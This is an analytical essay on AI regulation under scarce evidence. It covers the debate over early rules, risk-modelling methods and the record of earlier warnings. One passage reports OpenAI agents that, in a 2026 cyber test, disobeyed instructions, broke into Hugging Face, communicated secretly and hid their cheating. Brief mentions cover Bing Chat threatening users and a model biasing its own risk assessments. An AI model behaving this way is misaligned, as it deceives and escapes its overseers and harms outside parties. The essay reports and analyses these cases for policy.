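Companies also decide what outsiders learn. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, an AI search assistant that sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft dealt with the problem but never published a report on how its decisions led to that behaviour. A run of successes can also mislead people. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine times without disaster before it exploded in 1986, and engineers took the warnings less seriously because of that record.

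Casper and colleagues also question motives. Five of the 2024 article's seventeen authors had undisclosed ties to companies, and tobacco and fossil-fuel interests once called for more evidence in order to delay regulation. These ties are a fair reason to read the article carefully, but they don't refute it. Evidence about AI can also be biased towards alarm. Narayanan and Kapoor note that people often become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, so a survey of researchers may overstate how dangerous it is.

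The paper distinguishes substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, from process rules, which govern how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules produce the missing knowledge.

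They list fifteen such measures, including registers of frontier models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By their count in February 2025, the EU had adopted nine in full and five in part. Britain and the United States had each fully adopted only one, a public institute to study AI. California has since adopted several through SB 53.

The two sides disagree less than their tone suggests. The 2024 article also calls for a register, incident reporting and monitoring, although it doesn't specify regulators' role in them. The California report that Bommasani later helped to write recommends similar disclosures. Neither side thinks that thin evidence requires a ban or justifies failing to gather more.

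They differ mainly over how much to require of companies now, and Casper and colleagues have the better argument. If disclosure is voluntary, a company can publish what flatters it and withhold the rest, and waiting longer won't correct that. A lawyer may even advise engineers not to write down a danger they have noticed, in case the document later appears in court.

Their confidence about costs is less convincing. They call the downside of requiring developers to register large models "practically negligible", which is probably right, but independent risk assessments cost more, and a low standard of evidence gives officials discretion that they may misuse. The fifteen measures would also provide little information about employment. Most of them document the model or the company. Only the reports on use and impact after release would be likely to show which occupations had changed, and only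 if officials asked for the right figures.

### Attention as a limited resource

The fourth complaint is that studying an imagined harm takes attention away from technologies already in use, even when nobody restricts anything. Nordmann calls ethical concern a scarce resource. While ethicists debated machines that might one day read thoughts, doctors were already using deep-brain stimulation, in which electrical signals change a patient's movements and mood. He thought the treatment deserved more of the ethicists' time.

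Several writers make the same complaint about AI. Harford worries that AI has distracted people from nuclear war, financial crises and pandemics. Narayanan and Kapoor think that a culture built around p(doom) works against a broader idea of safety. Breakthrough Journal criticises a 2025 study by RAND, an American research organisation, that tried to rule out various routes to extinction. The study excluded nuclear war because there are too few usable warheads to kill everyone, although they could kill hundreds of millions of people. A regulator who treated only extinction risks as important would neglect a disaster on that scale.

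Lazar replies that attention is not fixed. Campaigning about one danger may draw interest away from another or bring new people to both, and only evidence can show which. He adds that future harms may be worse than present ones, so nobody should dismiss them before investigating them.

He is probably right about public attention, which can grow. Staff and budgets are less flexible. A researcher whom AISI assigns to cyberattacks can't spend the same week studying clerical jobs, and a minister has time for only a few bills a year. The complaint is therefore a good reason to require that the staff time and money for each line of inquiry be justified against other uses, including work on harms that are already happening.

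The objection counts against some early warnings and in favour of others. Developers' frameworks most neglect employment and the gradual loss of autonomy, mainly because attention goes to catastrophes instead. Junior hiring is also already declining, whatever the cause. A regulator that took the objection seriously might move staff from studying extinction scenarios to studying labour statistics.

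Some people want early action for reasons other than extinction risk. In *This Harvard Prof Says AI Alignment Will BACKFIRE*, Shapira interviews Casper, who is relatively unworried about a rogue superintelligence. Casper supports a pause in AI development because he is more concerned that a handful of companies will control very powerful AI while the public grows weaker and more dependent. Refuting the extinction scenario does not address that concern.

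### Familiar remedies

Some sceptics accept that AI is dangerous but deny that it calls for anything new. Their best recent example is from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, during a cyber test. According to Breakthrough Journal, the agents disobeyed instructions, communicated secretly on message boards and covered up their cheating. The essay explains this behaviour by how OpenAI trained and tested the agents, not by a will of their own. During training, OpenAI had unknowingly rewarded cheating. It then gave the agents impossible tasks and almost unlimited computing power, put them in a poorly secured test environment and switched off its standard safeguards.

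A Bloomberg editorial of October 2026, reprinted in The Korea Times as *AI's risks are no reason for panic*, attributes the recent incidents to failures of oversight and engineering. It argues that companies can reduce these failures with security practices they already know, such as properly isolating a system and monitoring it continuously.

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread through society gradually, as electricity did. They prefer resilience, a society's ability to absorb a shock and recover from it, to limits on AI development. For example, better-protected hospital computers are useful against criminals whether or not they use AI, so a government can pay for them without first settling the argument about superintelligence.

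The weak point is that a developer can know a remedy and not apply it. OpenAI is one of the best-funded AI developers, and it still ran those agents in a badly secured environment. That suggests someone outside the company should check, and the Bloomberg editorial largely agrees. It asks Congress for much the same things that supporters of a duty to prepare want: mandatory confidential reports of dangerous abilities and incidents, clear rules on who pays for harm to outsiders, and funding for government testing.

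Lazar also doubts that society will always have time to adapt. Billions of people already use software from companies that build or finance frontier AI, and those companies can add a new model through an update. Employers will reorganise more slowly, as the delays in the employment data show, but a chatbot that suddenly became more persuasive could reach much of an electorate in a day.

The incidents of 2026 have weakened one kind of scepticism. In the 2024 dispute over SB 1047, opponents such as the congresswoman Zoe Lofgren argued that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from advanced models. Even the newsletter Transformer, which favoured regulation, conceded that nobody had yet seen AI carry out a catastrophic cyberattack. Since the Hugging Face attack, critics can no longer call it purely hypothetical that AI agents might disobey instructions and attack an outside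 organisation, although that attack happened in a test that went wrong and was not a catastrophe.

The Hugging Face attack is not evidence that AI will harm employment, public debate or autonomy. It was a specific event with an identifiable victim, and it involved engineering mistakes. Firms can stop hiring trainees without any engineer making a mistake, and the model may be working exactly as its developer intended. Someone who cites the attack as proof that AI will damage society in general is making the kind of leap that Nordmann criticised.

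Governments already have some remedies for those harms too, such as election law, consumer protection and unemployment insurance, but they may not fit. American unemployment insurance, for instance, generally pays people who have recently lost a job, so a graduate who has never been hired gets nothing from it. The sceptics are right that an authority should try existing remedies first, but it has to study the harm to find out whether those remedies reach the people affected.

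### What would change people's minds

The newsletter Transformer reasonably challenged those who ask for more evidence to name the evidence that would be enough. Someone who opposes every rule as premature but never says what observation would justify one may simply be against regulation. Transformer suggested if-then commitments as common ground, because a developer that never builds a dangerous model would never face the restrictions.

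Supporters of early action should also be asked what evidence would change their minds. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that hardly any available evidence can change people's views on extinction risk, and that forecasters therefore mostly keep the opinions they started with. If a supporter treats every incident as confirmation and every year without one as luck, nothing that happens can count against her warning, and there is no obvious point at which to lift a restriction based on it.

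Nobody yet knows whether the persuasive effects of repeated conversations with AI add up, but both sides could say what evidence would change their minds. A supporter of limits on AI campaigning could agree to drop her proposal if a year of weekly conversations had no more lasting effect than a single one. A sceptic could agree to accept limits if the effect kept growing and changed how people voted.

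Gradual disempowerment is harder to test, and people who believe it is a danger can reasonably change their minds slowly. Suppose one of them thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the danger is real. If it is real, she expects a 5 per cent chance each year of an unmistakable sign, such as a government that can no longer reverse a decision it has handed to AI. Ten years without a sign should lower her estimate only to about 20 per cent. But she would have said in advance what the sign was and how much its absence counted, so an official could ask her in 2036 whether she had lowered her estimate.

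## How risks are assessed when data are scarce

A 30 per cent estimate of the chance of gradual disempowerment is a judgement, and an official who has to act on it needs to know how the analyst reached it. When there are no past cases to count, analysts write scenarios, break the harm into causal steps, question experts under set rules, or have one group describe possible disasters and another quantify them.

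The EU's Code of Practice already calls on developers to model systemic risks with "state of the art" methods. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that the Code doesn't define those methods and that specialists don't agree on what they are. Their paper draws on a workshop with 22 experts and focuses on cyberattack, weapons and loss of control. It doesn't cover job losses, although they think some of the same problems may arise there.

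### Scenarios and pre-mortems

A scenario exercise starts with a decision and the factors that could change its outcome. Suppose British officials want to know whether the country will have enough experienced auditors in 2040. They pick two important questions that nobody can answer yet: whether AI will be able to audit a company's accounts with little supervision, and whether accounting firms will keep training juniors. Two answers to each question give four possible futures. For each, they write down how it came about, who gained or lost, and what people would have noticed first.

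This produces a list of consequences and early signs, but no probabilities. In the worst of the four futures, AI still makes serious mistakes but firms stopped hiring trainees years ago, so too few people can catch the mistakes. Officials can then look for measures that would help in several futures. A yearly count of trainees would be useful in all four, whereas a programme to retrain redundant auditors would be wasted in the two where AI can't do their work.

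In a pre-mortem, participants assume that the disaster has already happened, and each writes down what caused it before the group compares answers. The psychologist Gary Klein popularised the technique for business projects, where people often keep quiet about a plan's weaknesses once their boss has approved it.

In October 2026 Harvard's Belfer Center published a pre-mortem of a major AI-enabled terrorist attack. Stephen Casper, a co-author, told the Harvard Gazette that the group hoped to help prevent such an attack or, failing that, to speed up an informed discussion afterwards to prevent another. The group defined the attack by its casualties and cost, then looked for ways it could happen.

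Casper finds it easier to predict how an attack would happen than when. He expects one to involve either an open model or a closed model with poor safeguards, because a well-protected closed model is hard to misuse. On timing, he said only that credible risks could arise "within months, or a year or two, if not now". He is less certain about biology and chemistry than about hacking, because researchers publish less about them and no major incident has occurred. An authority could use his account to decide where to look, such as at the closed models with the weakest safeguards, but not how much to spend.

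The typical error is to judge a detailed story more probable than it is. In 1983 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported that people rated a deadly flood caused by a Californian earthquake as more probable than a deadly flood anywhere in North America, although the second includes the first. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, repeats a related complaint that speculative worst cases often shape claims about AI and terrorism more than demonstrated use does.

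A pre-mortem also can't reveal a harm that nobody chose as its starting point. A group that starts by assuming one attack has killed 50 people won't discover a slow fall in the number of trained auditors, though another group could start from that fall.

### Causal chains

Nuclear engineers had to estimate the chance of accidents that had never happened. According to Jackson and colleagues, the American Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was the first large-scale use of diagrams called fault trees and event trees. A fault tree starts from the accident and works back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. An event tree starts from a first failure and works forward, branching wherever a safety system could work or fail. Analysts estimate a probability for each branch and multiply along the path. If a main pump fails once in 100 years and the backup fails one time in 50 when needed,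 both fail together about once in 5,000 years.

Multiplying the separate failure probabilities of two pumps greatly underestimates the chance that both fail if a single flood can disable them both. Jackson and colleagues find that most current models of AI risk also treat their quantities as independent, which is rarely justified. An AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping it escape detection. Checking for such links is laborious because five quantities form ten pairs that might be related, and ten form 45.

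GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* uses historical cases and expert estimates to convert test results into a yearly risk. In one hypothetical case, AI raises by 10 percentage points the share of science and engineering undergraduates who could make a pathogen as complex as influenza, and also gives significant help in a study of attack planning. The annual chance of an epidemic started by a lone terrorist might then rise from 0.1 to 0.6 per cent.

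The author equates this with about 10,000 expected deaths a year. Almost every year would have no such epidemic, but a year that had one could have well over a million deaths. Six specialists and five superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts) reviewed the GovAI report and gave similar medians, but all the forecasts were highly uncertain.

### A four-step chain for a societal harm

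The same method can handle a harm that builds up slowly. Here is an invented chain for the auditors, in which each step is between 20 and 60 per cent likely if the earlier ones have happened:

1. By 2031, AI leads accounting firms to halve their intake of trainees.
2. The intake stays that low for ten years.
3. Neither universities nor better AI makes up for the lost training.
4. The shortage of experienced auditors lets large frauds go unnoticed.

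Multiplying the four low figures gives 0.16 per cent (0.2⁴), and multiplying the four high ones gives 13 per cent (0.6⁴). The top of the range is 81 times the bottom, although the high figure for each step is only three times the low one.

Whether such a wide range is useful depends on the decision. Suppose the frauds would cost £10 billion, so that the expected loss is between £16 million and £1.3 billion. Officials could compare three measures with it:

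| Measure | Cost | Share of the damage it would avoid | Value at 0.16% | Value at 13% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey trainee numbers and respond early | £2 million | A fifth | £3 million | £260 million |
| Subsidise training places | £100 million | Half | £8 million | £650 million |
| Ban AI from audits | £3 billion | All | £16 million | £1.3 billion |

Across the whole range, the survey is worth its cost and the ban is not. But the range isn't enough to decide on the subsidy, or to choose between waiting and preparing in the earlier worked example, where the two were equally good at 2.5 per cent.

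These conclusions also depend on the £10 billion figure. If the frauds could cost anywhere from £1 billion to £100 billion, the survey might be a waste of money at the low end of that range, and the ban might be well worth its cost at the high end.

The product reaches either end of the range only if all four guesses are wrong in the same direction. If the errors are unrelated and every value within each step's range is equally likely, the product will be between about 0.8 and 6 per cent nine times out of ten. But someone who is pessimistic about AI at the first step may well be pessimistic at the other three. Officials could reduce that danger by asking different people about each step, for example labour economists about trainee numbers and fraud investigators about frauds.

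Officials can also use the chain to decide what to watch. By 2031 they will know whether firms have halved their intake, although they may still disagree about the cause. If AI has clearly caused such a fall, the remaining three steps give a probability of 0.8 to 22 per cent. If the intake hasn't fallen, the first step has failed, and officials should drop the forecast or give it a new date.

A chain follows only one route to the harm. This one leaves out the possibility that AI tools might miss frauds even in a profession full of experienced people. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe warned that many current estimates may be lower bounds because they leave out other routes. They also doubted that extra detail improves a model when the data are poor, because the detail can make the result look more accurate than it is.

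Jackson and colleagues favour building several models of the same danger. Two models may give different estimates of the damage but both predict that a subsidy would do more good than a ban, and officials can use that ranking. The shared prediction is weaker evidence for the ranking if both models rely on the same guess.

Insurers can check a flood model against flood records, but nobody can check a model of an AI catastrophe this way unless one occurs. Analysts can at least vary each input to see which ones change the result. A model of a slow societal harm is easier to check, since the harm's early steps may become visible years before the worst damage.

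### Questioning experts

The probabilities in a chain are often experts' estimates. Organisers collect and combine these estimates through a structured procedure called expert elicitation, partly because the most senior person in an ordinary meeting can sway everyone else.

When data are scarce, a risk assessment first needs a question with a definite answer. "Will AI damage accountancy?" is too vague, but anyone can check in 2032 whether British accountancy firms took on fewer than half as many trainees in 2031 as in 2022. Answers are also hard to use when a question combines several outcomes. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) describes a survey in which researchers from MIT and the University of Queensland asked 272 experts about 24 risks. It summarises one result as a one-in-five chance, within five years, of AI "gaining dangerous weapons capabilities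 or causing mass harm that could kill millions". This figure covers both a model that gains such capabilities but harms nobody and one that kills millions, so a minister can't tell from it which to expect.

Each expert then answers alone, often with a low, a middle and a high estimate, so that nobody copies a colleague, and discussion follows. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes this process in the forecasting tournament on extinction risk. The 170 participants submitted their own forecasts, discussed them online, experts with experts and superforecasters with superforecasters, and could then submit new ones. Discussion can bring out facts that only one person knew, but it can also lead people to agree without making their forecasts more accurate.

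Organisers may give all the experts' answers equal weight, or give more weight to experts who have shown that they can estimate well. In 1991 Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft, set out the best-known method of weighting by performance. Experts answer test questions from their own field whose answers the organisers know but the experts don't. For each question, they give a range that should contain the true answer nine times out of ten.

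An expert whose ranges contain the true answer nine times in ten should miss about two of 20 test questions. Someone who misses nine is almost certainly overconfident, because the first expert would miss nine or more only about once in 17,000 sets of questions. Cooke's method gives the overconfident expert's views almost no weight. The method also rewards narrow ranges, since anyone can avoid misses by giving very wide ones, such as zero to a billion.

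Risk assessors struggle to find good questions for testing how well experts can foresee AI's effects. They can ask auditors how many trainees firms hired last year, but an accurate answer doesn't prove that an auditor can predict hiring after AI has changed the job market.

Finally, the organisers pool the answers, and their choice of formula can greatly change the result. If three experts put the probability of a harm at 0.1, 1 and 20 per cent, the ordinary average is 7 per cent. The median is 1 per cent, and the geometric mean (the cube root of the three estimates multiplied together) is 1.3 per cent. An official who saw only the average wouldn't know that two of the three experts thought the harm much less likely.

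Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, used a method close to Cooke's weighting. They surveyed 77 forecasters about the trial in which novices attempted virus laboratory work with and without AI, then used 12 questions with known outcomes to identify the most accurate fifth. All 77 had also estimated the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage. The median estimate was 0.3 per cent for the whole group and 0.18 per cent for the most accurate fifth.

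That difference is small compared with the disagreement within the group. A quarter of the forecasters gave 0.005 per cent or less and another quarter gave 1 per cent or more, a 200-fold gap. After 65 of them saw the trial's results and each other's forecasts, their new estimates were much closer together. The survey can't show how much of this convergence came from the evidence and how much from conformity.

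Knowledge of the subject didn't guarantee good forecasts. The median virologist expected 40 per cent of the novices with AI to complete the core tasks, and the median superforecaster expected 16 per cent, but 5.2 per cent did. The groups of forecasters were small and the differences between them weren't statistically significant, so this is weak evidence for choosing general forecasters over specialists.

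People who understand both AI and another field, such as epidemiology, are scarce and expensive, so some researchers use language models to simulate experts. Jackson and colleagues report promising correlations between simulated and human estimates, but they consider it circular to use AI to judge the dangers of AI. A more capable model might recognise that it is being used to assess AI risk and bias its answers.

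### A capability that arrived five years early

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study of biological risk, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, showed how hard it is to predict AI. The institute, which called the study the largest of its kind, surveyed 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. They answered between December 2024 and February 2025, according to a TIME article on Wish Pittsburgh.

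Participants estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, whether by accident or on purpose. They then estimated it again under 13 assumptions about what AI could do, and under various safeguards. The table gives some of the specialists' median answers:

| Assumption | Chance of an epidemic in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists at solving problems with experiments | 1.5% |
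| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but developers block jailbreaks and DNA suppliers must screen customers and orders | 0.4% |

A jailbreak is a prompt that bypasses a model's safeguards. If the specialists are right, familiar precautions would remove most of the added danger.

Most forecasters surveyed for *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* didn't expect AI to match a team of virologists until after 2030. According to the study's abstract, the researchers checked for this ability because the forecasters had linked it to a large rise in risk. OpenAI's o3 model matched the team in April 2025, about two months after the survey ended.

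The conditional estimates remained usable even though the dates were wrong. In April 2025, a health minister could have moved from 0.3 to 1.5 per cent without commissioning another survey, but it is less clear that she should have. Months after o3's result, Parry and colleagues questioned forecasters who gave a median of 0.3 per cent for a slightly broader event. This suggests that forecasters may find an ability more alarming before it exists, or that passing the test showed less about the danger than the specialists had assumed. It doesn't prove that anyone changed their mind, because the two groups were made up of different people.

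Forecasters in one study underestimated how soon AI would do well on a virology test, while those in the other overestimated how much it would help novices in a laboratory. Officials therefore can't correct expert forecasts by assuming that experts always underestimate or always overestimate the risk.

Economists could use conditional questions to study employment, such as what graduate unemployment might be in 2030 if AI can do a junior auditor's work for a whole day without supervision. If AI could do that in 2027, officials would already have an estimate of the possible effect on graduate unemployment, and would know to look for evidence that the estimate was wrong.

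### Dark speculation

Experts can estimate only the dangers that somebody thought to ask about. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to keep identifying new ones. It distinguishes disasters that have happened, those that people have only imagined and those that nobody has imagined yet. Analysts who rely on history miss the last two groups. The paper calls this the "Lucretius problem", the tendency to treat the worst event in memory as the worst that can happen.

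One proposed model for assessing risks when data are scarce is an exercise for American insurers. A federal terrorism insurance programme required them to estimate their losses from a hypothetical car bomb that spread radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday in September 2023. The scenario also specified the wind. No such attack had ever happened, but the details were specific enough that a company could work out which of its customers would be affected.

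For AI, the procedure would have six steps:

1. An agency writes a detailed story of one disaster, including who acts, what they do and in what order.
2. A separate group of underwriters, who price risks for insurers, estimates how likely the event is and how much damage it would do.
3. Meanwhile, the underwriters update their figures for disasters that have really happened.
4. The agency combines the real and imagined disasters into one estimate.
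5. It publishes the story and the estimate.
6. It writes a new story, and the process starts again.

In the simplest version, the expected yearly loss from an event is its yearly frequency multiplied by its average damage. If the underwriters expect an event to happen once in 500 years and cause £5 billion of damage, it adds £10 million a year to the estimate. If an analyst who doesn't use the method has a 30 per cent chance of thinking of the event anyway, her estimate will be £7 million a year lower on average.

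The writers and underwriters work separately because a vivid story can frighten the people who wrote it. Underwriters who did not write it may judge a horrifying event very improbable. This check fails if the underwriters share the writers' fears. Carpenter and colleagues find that exaggerated estimates are most likely to set off a false alarm in the early rounds, when there are few other estimates to offset them.

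Carpenter and colleagues' mathematics doesn't show that the method gets closer to the truth. The £7 million shortfall is measured against the underwriters' own figure, which may be wrong. The researchers allow for errors in the damage estimates but assume that these average out to zero, whereas errors about unseen dangers may all be in the same direction. The Atlanta exercise was also easier, because it asked insurers to estimate losses and not the probability of an attack. Carpenter and colleagues accept that the best way to find out whether the method is useful is to try it.

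The procedure suits most societal risks badly. It is designed to count only sudden losses, not slow changes, so it would miss years of falling trainee numbers and include only the frauds at the end. Officials could instead ask economists to estimate a loss for each year, but that would be a different calculation.

Even without figures, the stories could help by showing where somebody might have prevented the harm. In the auditors' case, that point might be the year in which firms first cut their intake. But malicious people could learn from a published story about an attack.

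### What makes a thinly evidenced assessment defensible

A guess made with any of these methods is still a guess, not a measurement, but officials can insist on an assessment that critics can check and correct. Six features would help. Jackson and colleagues directly support three of them. The other three are inferences from the cases described here and in earlier sections, not an established standard.

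| Feature | Basis | For the auditors |
|---|---|---|
| A named mechanism | Jackson and colleagues ask for a causal path from an ability to a harm | AI does trainees' work, so firms hire fewer of them |
| Stated assumptions | Jackson and colleagues value modelling partly because it makes assumptions clear | No other form of training replaces the lost places |
| Disclosed disagreement | Jackson and colleagues treat differences between models as information | The lowest and highest estimates appear beside the median, with reasons |
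| Rival explanations | Inference from the dispute over AI, remote work and junior hiring | Remote work or lower demand for audits may explain the fall |
| Signs that would refute it | Inference from the four-step chain | Trainee numbers recover while firms use AI more and more |
| A review date | Inference from the early arrival of o3's virology skills; Jackson and colleagues call for updating but set no date | Every two years, or sooner if AI completes an audit unsupervised |

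When forecasters disagree about a risk, assessors need to know their reasons as well as their numbers. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, participants differed over how much of the risk of future catastrophe to attribute to AI. Some thought AI would be so involved in everything that they could hardly imagine a catastrophe without it, while others saw large dangers that had little to do with AI. Two people could therefore expect the same disasters and still give very different figures for AI's share.

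An assessment can have all six features and still be wrong. The 2025 biology forecasts were badly wrong about timing, but the Forecasting Research Institute had named a specific test, so the mistake was obvious within months. The same evidence might not have disproved a vaguer forecast, such as that AI would become "dangerous in biology" after 2030.

Officials should also replace expert judgement with data where they can. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) lists real-world trials of AI's effects on mental health, with a gradual release as in clinical trials, among the research that experts consider most urgent. If a developer launched a companion chatbot in a few randomly chosen towns six months before the rest of the country, researchers could compare teenagers in the two groups of towns. They would learn little about effects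 that take years or spread between towns, but the next assessment would depend less on expert judgement.

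## How earlier warnings turned out

Few such trials exist yet, so officials still depend on forecasts. One way to decide how far to trust a forecast of harm is to check when earlier warnings were given, what evidence they were based on, what authorities did and what happened next.

### Warnings that authorities ignored

The best-known collection of such histories is the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, published in 2001. Its closing chapter, *Twelve late lessons*, explains that the editors asked for each of the 14 case studies to cover when the first credible scientific warning came and what regulators did about it.

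Regulators sometimes took decades to act on a warning. In 1898 a British factory inspector warned about asbestos dust, citing sick workers and the sharp particles visible under a microscope. Britain did not order asbestos factories to control dust until 1931, and it did not ban the last type of asbestos until 1999.

Governments were quicker with CFCs, gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators. In 1974 two chemists calculated that CFCs would destroy the ozone high in the atmosphere that blocks harmful ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, seven years before British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. In 1987 governments agreed to cut production worldwide.

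The warnings in this collection were all correct because the editors looked for harms that authorities had been slow to prevent. The collection is good evidence that regulators can take decades to act on a sound warning, but it isn't evidence of how often warnings are sound.

### The search for false alarms

The editors had asked industry for examples of precautions that turned out to be unnecessary, but received none they thought suitable. For the agency's second volume, in 2013, Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, looked for such examples themselves. They used 88 cases in which somebody had accused regulators of overreacting, which they had first analysed with a third researcher in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (2007). They judged only four to be real false alarms. Their list of cases breaks down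 as follows:

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| Scientists have not settled the question | 32 | Mobile phones and brain cancer |
| No regulator acted on the alarm | 11 | The measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine and autism |
| The critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk would increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
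| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

Saccharin causes bladder cancer in rats, so in 1977 the United States required a warning label on products that contained it. Scientists later concluded that it doesn't cause bladder cancer in people. The other false alarms were swine flu, a crop disease that American officials expected to devastate the 1971 maize harvest, and food irradiation, which the United States was long reluctant to allow.

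In January 1976, twelve soldiers at a base in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain of swine flu, and one died. The strain resembled the one that had killed at least 40 million people in 1918 and 1919, and every previous new strain had caused a major epidemic. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole population at a cost of $135 million. One member of the government's advisory committee suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of an epidemic, but the committee never properly discussed this. Officials had vaccinated about 40 million of 200 million people when they stopped. The epidemic never came, and some people died because of the programme. Ford's government could have met a duty to prepare by storing the vaccine, which would have done less harm than using it immediately.

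The low count of false alarms depends heavily on how Hansen and Tickner define the term. They count a case only if a regulator took a protective measure and scientists later had at least "high confidence", meaning 67 per cent or more, that the suspected risk did not exist. The scare over the MMR vaccine fails the first condition because health agencies kept recommending the vaccine. Vaccination rates in Britain still fell, so the warning did damage without leading to any regulation.

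The second condition is difficult to meet because scientists can rarely show that something is harmless. Hansen and Tickner note that the International Agency for Research on Cancer had classed only one substance as probably not carcinogenic. The result is therefore sensitive to the 32 undecided cases. Of the 32 other risks, which they judged either real or false, four were false, or one in eight. If all the undecided risks were also false, and regulators had acted on each of them, the share would rise to 36 out of 64, or more than half.

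In *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) objects that the original analysis called many highly uncertain risks "real". For example, it treated an assumption that children would swallow contaminated soil as evidence that dioxin was harming them. The 2013 list also puts the flavour enhancer MSG among the real risks, although American food regulators consider it generally safe. The list may also err in the opposite direction, since it leaves BSE undecided even though the human form of this cattle disease has killed 178 people in Britain. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might sort the cases differently.

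The choice of cases matters as much as the definition. Most of the 88 cases come from books and articles by critics of regulation, who presumably chose examples they found persuasive. It is therefore informative that so few proved to be false alarms. But nobody has drawn a random sample of precautionary measures and checked how many were needed, so the study can't support Hansen and Tickner's conclusion that false alarms are "few and far between".

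Their definition of a false alarm also excludes decisions to study a risk further, so an authority that only fulfils a duty to inquire cannot cause one, though it can still waste money or frighten people.

### Disinformation from GPT-2 to the 2024 elections

The first well-known warning about a particular language model came from its developer. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, which could turn a headline into a plausible news story, but withheld the full model because it feared people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam. OpenAI based this fear on the quality of the model's writing, since nobody had yet used it in a disinformation campaign. No regulator acted. OpenAI released a small version first and then larger ones in stages. Its *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* (2019) shows that the company was prepared to change this plan if someone misused the version it had just released.

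OpenAI published the full model that November. The security company Sophos (2019) quoted OpenAI as having seen "no strong evidence of misuse" so far, though OpenAI added that it couldn't know about every threat. The warning was wrong about GPT-2, whose writing soon looked clumsy beside its successors'. But OpenAI had also said that the problems of large models would grow, and that claim was harder to disprove.

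The fear returned before the 2024 elections, this time mainly about deepfakes, realistic fake images, audio or video made with AI. In January 2024 the World Economic Forum called misinformation and disinformation the world's most severe short-term risk. That month, thousands of New Hampshire voters received a call in which a copy of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the primary. In an August debate, *Will AI-Generated Misinformation Impact the Results of the 2024 Presidential Election?* (Farid and McIsaac, 2024), the computer scientist Hany Farid wrote that AI-generated misinformation "will definitely impact the 2024 election", but that nobody knew how much. This forecast is almost impossible to refute, because a single changed vote would confirm it.

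Lawmakers acted quickly. The R Street Institute's *Voters Should Prepare for AI Deepfakes Targeting Election Process* counts 20 American states with laws on AI-generated election misinformation, 15 of which passed them in 2024. Most require a label, while California, Minnesota and Texas ban some deceptive content. A federal judge put one of California's laws on hold because it might violate free speech.

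Deepfakes seem to have affected the 2024 elections much less than many people feared. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined every use of AI that WIRED had recorded in that year's elections worldwide. In 39 of the 78 cases, nobody was trying to deceive anyone. For instance, one candidate who had lost his voice openly used a copy of it to talk to voters. Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that people could have made each of the other 39 items without AI for a few hundred dollars at most. During the American campaign, "cheap fakes", such as misleadingly edited videos, were seven times as common as AI-generated fakes.

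Kapoor and Narayanan's explanation is that AI makes false content cheaper to produce but not to distribute. People mostly believe misinformation that fits what they already think, so more of it competes for the attention of the same readers. The Biden call illustrates how little production costs matter. According to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*, a street magician made the recording in 20 minutes for $1, but the consultant who hired him faced a $6 million fine and 13 criminal charges.

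This is good evidence against a flood of deepfakes in 2024, but it has limits. Kapoor and Narayanan had already predicted that AI wouldn't cause a misinformation disaster, so they were checking their own forecast. They counted known cases and did not measure votes, and a database compiled from public reports will miss fakes shared in private groups. PolitiFact also quotes a researcher who thinks deepfakes were quite effective at stirring up hostility between parties.

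The question remains open for later elections. In April 2026, The American Prospect's *American Politics Inundated With AI Deepfakes* described far more deepfakes, and Sarah Kreps of Cornell University warned that new laws would be "addressing yesterday's problems". Warnings in 2024 also concentrated on fake recordings, but the strongest evidence of persuasion by AI now comes from experiments with conversations, so a regulator who had prepared only for deepfakes would have overlooked the risk of persuasion through conversation.

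### Cyberattack

The warning about hacking has held up much better. In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) considered attacks possible with existing AI or with AI plausible within five years. They expected AI to do work that had required skilled people, so that more attackers could strike more targets more often. Their evidence was indirect. AI had recently become good at recognising images, generating realistic faces and playing difficult games, and the same techniques seemed likely to work on other tasks.

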